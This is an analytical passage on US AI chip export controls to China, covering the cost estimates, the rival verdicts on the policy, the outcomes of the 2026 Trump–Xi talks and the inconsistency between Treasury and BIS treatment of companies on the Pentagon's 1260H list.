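The proposed investment limits could make foreign companies wary of Americans as well as American products. An American executive at a European company would personally have to report certain Chinese deals to the Treasury, and the company could avoid this by hiring a non-American instead. Rhodium Group mentions concern that the rules "cast US persons as liabilities". Nobody seems to have estimated how many jobs Americans would lose as a result, but the effect would probably be greatest in companies that do many deals in China.

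### Comparing the costs

Several of the largest figures come from sources with a stake in the answer, as the last column of the table below shows. Applied and Lam would gain from looser rules, though securities law gives them good reason to be careful with forecasts to investors. The New York Fed's researchers and the Geological Survey have no obvious commercial interest. The figures overlap and cover different periods, so they can't be added up.

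| Cost | Size | Certainty | Who bears it | Interested source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales lost in China | Close to zero while chips are scarce, at most $37 billion of profit a year | Low | Nvidia, AMD and their shareholders | Yes, Huang for the upper figure |
| Unsold chips made for China | $5.3 billion of charges in 2025, some since reversed | High | Nvidia and AMD | Yes, but from company accounts |
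| Market value of suppliers | $130 billion in total, from earlier controls | Medium | Shareholders | No |
| Research lost in a complete break with China | $14 billion in the first year | Low | American chip industry | Yes, partly industry-funded |
| Tool sales lost if the affiliates rule returns | $1.2 billion of sales a year | Medium | Applied Materials and Lam Research | Yes, company forecasts |
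| A complete gallium and germanium ban | $3.4 billion of GDP | Medium | American chip and electronics makers | No |
| A rare-earth cutoff | Unknown, possibly the largest cost | Low | Carmakers, arms makers and allies | No estimate |
| Cancelled data centres in South-East Asia | Up to half of signed future capacity | Low | Malaysia and its neighbours, local operators and lenders | Possibly, an unnamed former project manager |

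## The rival verdicts on the whole mix

People who agree on most of the facts reach opposite verdicts on US policy because its costs and benefits are so uncertain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the restrictions are about right. Others call the mix too permissive, too restrictive, too light on investment at home, or aimed at the wrong goal. These views can overlap. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, wants to keep American AI from China's military and also to "rein in unlimited development" of AI in general.

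### Too permissive

Many members of both parties in Congress think China gets too much American computing power. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained of smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access. If advanced chips are going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Warren, the committee's top Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of raising profits at the expense of national security. Tao notes that Michael McCaul, a House Republican, expects both parties to support chip-export legislation in the next Congress.

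Think tanks such as the Institute for Progress and IAPS want fewer chip sales to China. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in July, saying "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic would face weaker competitors if Chinese developers had less compute.

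Members of Congress also have little to gain from defending Nvidia now. Jensen Huang resigned in November over a reported affair with Alice Huang, the head of Megaspeed, whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. China denies the spying allegations. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate committee, he said he had never given her confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks after he resigned, saying input from the US government had made it confident he was no security risk, according to Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026).

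The case for tightening assumes that more compute would soon make Chinese AI much better, and that China can't get that compute elsewhere. The first assumption is plausible. If Beijing let in every chip that BIS has approved, China's lag would shrink by two to three and a half months.

A lower limit on licensed chip sales to China would change little unless BIS also enforced its existing rules. Licensed sales have given China roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents so far, while Chinese companies have smuggled or rented about 1.7 million. The smuggling was already illegal, and large rentals now need a licence.

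Scott's complaints are also mostly about evasion, so his criticism differs from Amodei's. The evidence that enforcement is too weak is stronger than the evidence that the limits are too loose. But the approved chips are a risk, because Beijing could admit them at any time.

### Too restrictive

Huang is the best-known defender of sales and has the most obvious interest in them. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he wrote in remarks for two House committees on 1 December. EconoTimes summarises his argument as a warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and set technical standards.

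Others who favour sales include Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and the economists at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which is partly funded by industry. Beijing also objects to the controls. Its commerce ministry said on 17 November that the remote access rule interfered with normal trade and disrupted chip supply chains.

The comparison with 5G is partly right. Huge orders at home helped Huawei become the largest maker of mobile network equipment by spreading its research costs over more sales and letting it charge less abroad. But the United States had no large maker of that equipment by the time 5G arrived, whereas in AI chips, Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, which can't get enough memory to supply even its home market.

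Huang's argument also works only if Washington decides whether Huawei has a protected market, and at present Beijing decides that. Nvidia said in a securities filing that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell every H200 covered by its licences, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the chips in the first half of its financial year. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

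In his Senate statement, Huang asked for less than one might expect. He said the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. The January rule already does roughly that by allowing sales of an older chip and capping them at half of American shipments. So Nvidia and the administration probably still disagree mainly over newer chips and rentals, although Nvidia is under investigation and so also has good reason to ask for little in public.

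Chinese commentators put more weight on self-sufficiency. According to Asia Times (2026), their consensus in July was that more curbs would only push Chinese companies to build their own AI ecosystem. But Xiang Ligang, a telecom expert whom Tao interviewed for the state-run Global Times, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". Another analyst in the same article thought a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to Chinese chips.

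Both verdicts could be right, because controls can slow China for several years and leave it more independent afterwards. Which effect matters more depends on how long the competition lasts.

### Strong on denial, weak on investment

Other critics say Washington works hard to slow China down but does too little to speed America up. OpenAI made this argument about electricity in October 2025, when it told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. It urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts a year. The technology writer Dan Wang makes a broader version of the argument in his 2025 book *Breakneck*, which contrasts a Chinese "engineering state" that builds quickly with an American "lawyerly society" that is better at stopping things. Universities and scientific societies say much the same about research budgets.

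These critics have interests too, since OpenAI needs the power stations and universities would receive the research money. But the record mostly supports their criticism. The administration has asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half, Commerce cancelled most of its chip research awards, and a new H-1B visa for a foreign engineer can cost an employer $100,000.

The best reply is that export controls and domestic investment aren't alternatives. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, had a budget of about $191 million in 2024, around 2% of the National Science Foundation's, so abolishing the controls would free almost no money for science. Replacing the controls with investment would also be expensive, because a country with five times its rival's compute has to add five chips to gain as much lead as it gets by denying its rival one.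 If China has 3 million H100-equivalents and American compute grows fourfold a year, keeping another million from China adds about two and a half months to the American lead. To gain the same lead by building, the United States would need 5 million more of its own. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, they would cost $125 billion to $150 billion, more than three times the CHIPS Act's money for factories.

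This comparison favours denial too much, because it leaves out the other uses of the extra American chips, such as running businesses and laboratories. It also omits visas and permits, which cost the government very little. The criticism is hard to answer on those two points.

The critics are therefore right that Washington should do more at home, but that doesn't justify scaling back its measures abroad. Domestic and foreign measures compete mainly for the attention of senior officials and members of Congress, who have spent much of the autumn on Nvidia.

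### The wrong goal

The most fundamental criticism is that the United States shouldn't try to maximise its lead. The essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments are giving up safety rules in the hope of a technological lead that won't last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. On this view, a race makes accidents and misuse more likely in both countries, and treating China as an enemy makes it harder to agree on limits.

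Chinese officials and academics also favour cooperation. Xi Jinping said in September that the two countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). China is behind and would gain if Washington relaxed its controls, so it has an interest in making this argument. The argument isn't wrong for that reason, but China's interest is a reason to ask what Beijing would give up in return.

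There is some evidence that competition weakens regulation. In his July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, Trump told agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that during the September 2026 summit, Trump said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. But Trump opposes regulation in many industries where China hardly matters, so it's unclear how much stricter he would be without a race.

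In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei made the main argument on the other side, that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully. A leading developer with a six-month head start can test a model for five extra months and still release it first, which a two-week head start wouldn't allow.

This argument has a gap, because the leading American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer, often only weeks behind. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a month of one another and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If one of the three delays a model by two months for safety tests, it falls behind the other two long before the Chinese developer catches up. The lead over China gives American companies time for safety work only if they slow down together, under a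 law or an agreement. Washington has not required that. Warren's combination of tight controls and domestic regulation is more coherent in this respect than tight controls alone.

A lead can also help defenders without anyone slowing down. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. If American models find software flaws several months before an open-weight Chinese model can, companies have those months to fix them. This is a good argument, but it applies only to companies that install fixes promptly. The attacks that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 exploited flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

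The strongest objection to giving up the race is that neither government could check whether the other had stopped. A secret training run needs only a large data centre, which has innocent uses too, unlike a missile silo or a test site. Better export enforcement might help. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and who is using them, and the location checks and reporting that would catch smugglers provide some of that information. Beijing is unlikely to accept such checks while it sees them only as a way to hold China back, though it might if they applied to both countries.

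### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi have met three times this year, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | What officials reported about AI | What they put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on guardrails | Nothing signed |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, a continuing dialogue and faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments announced the channel, but there was no binding agreement |
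| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | China's account mentions only human control of AI in general |

Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that nobody had signed anything at the May meeting, while Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation "remain promising". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw some promise in the new channels for dialogue but were unsure how much would come of them.

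The September channel is the most concrete result. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments announced it after the summit, which produced no major breakthroughs. An incident channel would let one government warn the other about an AI system that is out of control, or explain that an attack was not deliberate. It requires little trust and no inspections, which is probably why the two sides could agree on it, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

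The White House said the leaders had also agreed at the summit to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November.

The November agreement on military AI would be more important if it held. Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described it more narrowly as a promise that no "major military operation" would start without a human. Neither version specifies what the human has to do, so an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute would count as involved despite having hardly any control.

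It's also unclear whether China thinks it agreed to this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate on AI risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention chips or any agreement on military AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered far fewer weapons than the new promise, but both governments included it in their written accounts.

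No public account of these talks describes trading chip controls for promises on AI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The controls and the wider relationship do seem to have affected each other. Asked about restricting chips, Trump said that "you could have a blow-up with China" and that he understood both sides, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

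The timing in November suggests that Washington may have held back to please Xi, but if so, only selectively. BIS announced the much broader rule on remote access before the Shenzhen meeting. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List only afterwards, although several departments had wanted the listing for months. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new chip curbs among the things that could test the truce.

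Washington could bargain more directly by offering China something in return for inspections of large Chinese data centres. More H200 licences would be a weak incentive, because Beijing has refused most of the H200s it could already have. Rentals might be a stronger one, since Chinese developers clearly want them and Washington can stop them if China breaks its promise.

### Chips for companies on the Pentagon's list

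Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD received approval to buy American AI chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with alleged military ties. The Treasury proposes to ban Americans from investing in any Chinese company that develops AI. The table shows how the rules would treat a company like Tencent if the Treasury adopts its proposal.

| What an American company wants to do | Treatment | Who decides |
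|---|---|---|
| Sell it H200s | Case-by-case review | BIS |
| Sell it B200s | Presumption of denial | BIS |
| Supply a data centre abroad that rents it a large amount of compute | Case-by-case review | BIS |
| Rent it compute inside the United States | No licence | Nobody |
| Invest in one of its private AI subsidiaries | Ban | Treasury |
| Buy its listed shares | Generally legal | Treasury |

The strictness of the rules bears little relation to how much each transaction would help China. A $5 million investment would be illegal, even though it would pay for at most 200 H200s. Yet BIS has approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, which would shorten China's lag by about half a month if they all arrived.

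The approvals were legal because the 1260H list mainly restricts contracts with the Pentagon and doesn't ban exports. According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. That timing can't explain the approvals for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025, almost a year before the first of these licences.

One defence of the current rules is that selling chips to a Chinese company is different from investing in it. BIS can cap sales, have the chips tested and stop issuing licences, and a chip is outdated in a few years, whereas an investor's advice stays with the company for good. If sales also keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, it makes sense to allow chip sales to a company while barring investment in it.

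This explains why the Treasury might be stricter than BIS in general, but not why the two treat the 1260H list so differently. The Treasury would treat a listing as grounds for banning a chip investment, while BIS approved chips for a company that was already on the list. If the list is good evidence of military ties, it should matter at least as much for chips, which an army can use directly. BIS's condition that the chips aren't for military use helps little because exporters can't verify it.

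Disagreement between departments explains more. Bessent said in November that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US trade representative had all wanted to put Megaspeed on an export control list. In *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, Catalini and Rugaber quote him as saying that "Commerce has the pen" and "my deputy has been pushing this for months". They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China.

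Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Bessent and Lutnick had clashed in the White House over China chip security. The administration disputes that account, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026), and Bessent later said that all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions. But Trump said the two held "different views" on China, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Cabinet Disputes Span Air Travel, Iran War and China Policy* (2026).

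But the departments share responsibility with Trump, who personally announced the H200 sales, and Congress, which required the Treasury to write new investment rules. BIS approved the chips months before the Treasury published its proposal, and by then opinion in Washington was becoming less favorable to sales. The result looks more like several decisions by different people than a plan, and the president has backed both sides.

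The division between the Treasury and BIS may not last. Rhodium Group sees the investment proposal as a sign that competition with China will limit Trump's willingness to make deals, and suggests watching whether BIS takes a similar approach, perhaps under new leadership. If BIS starts to refuse chip sales to companies on the 1260H list, such as Tencent, it has probably adopted the Treasury's view. If it keeps approving those sales while the Treasury bans even small investments, officials should at least explain what they think the list is for.
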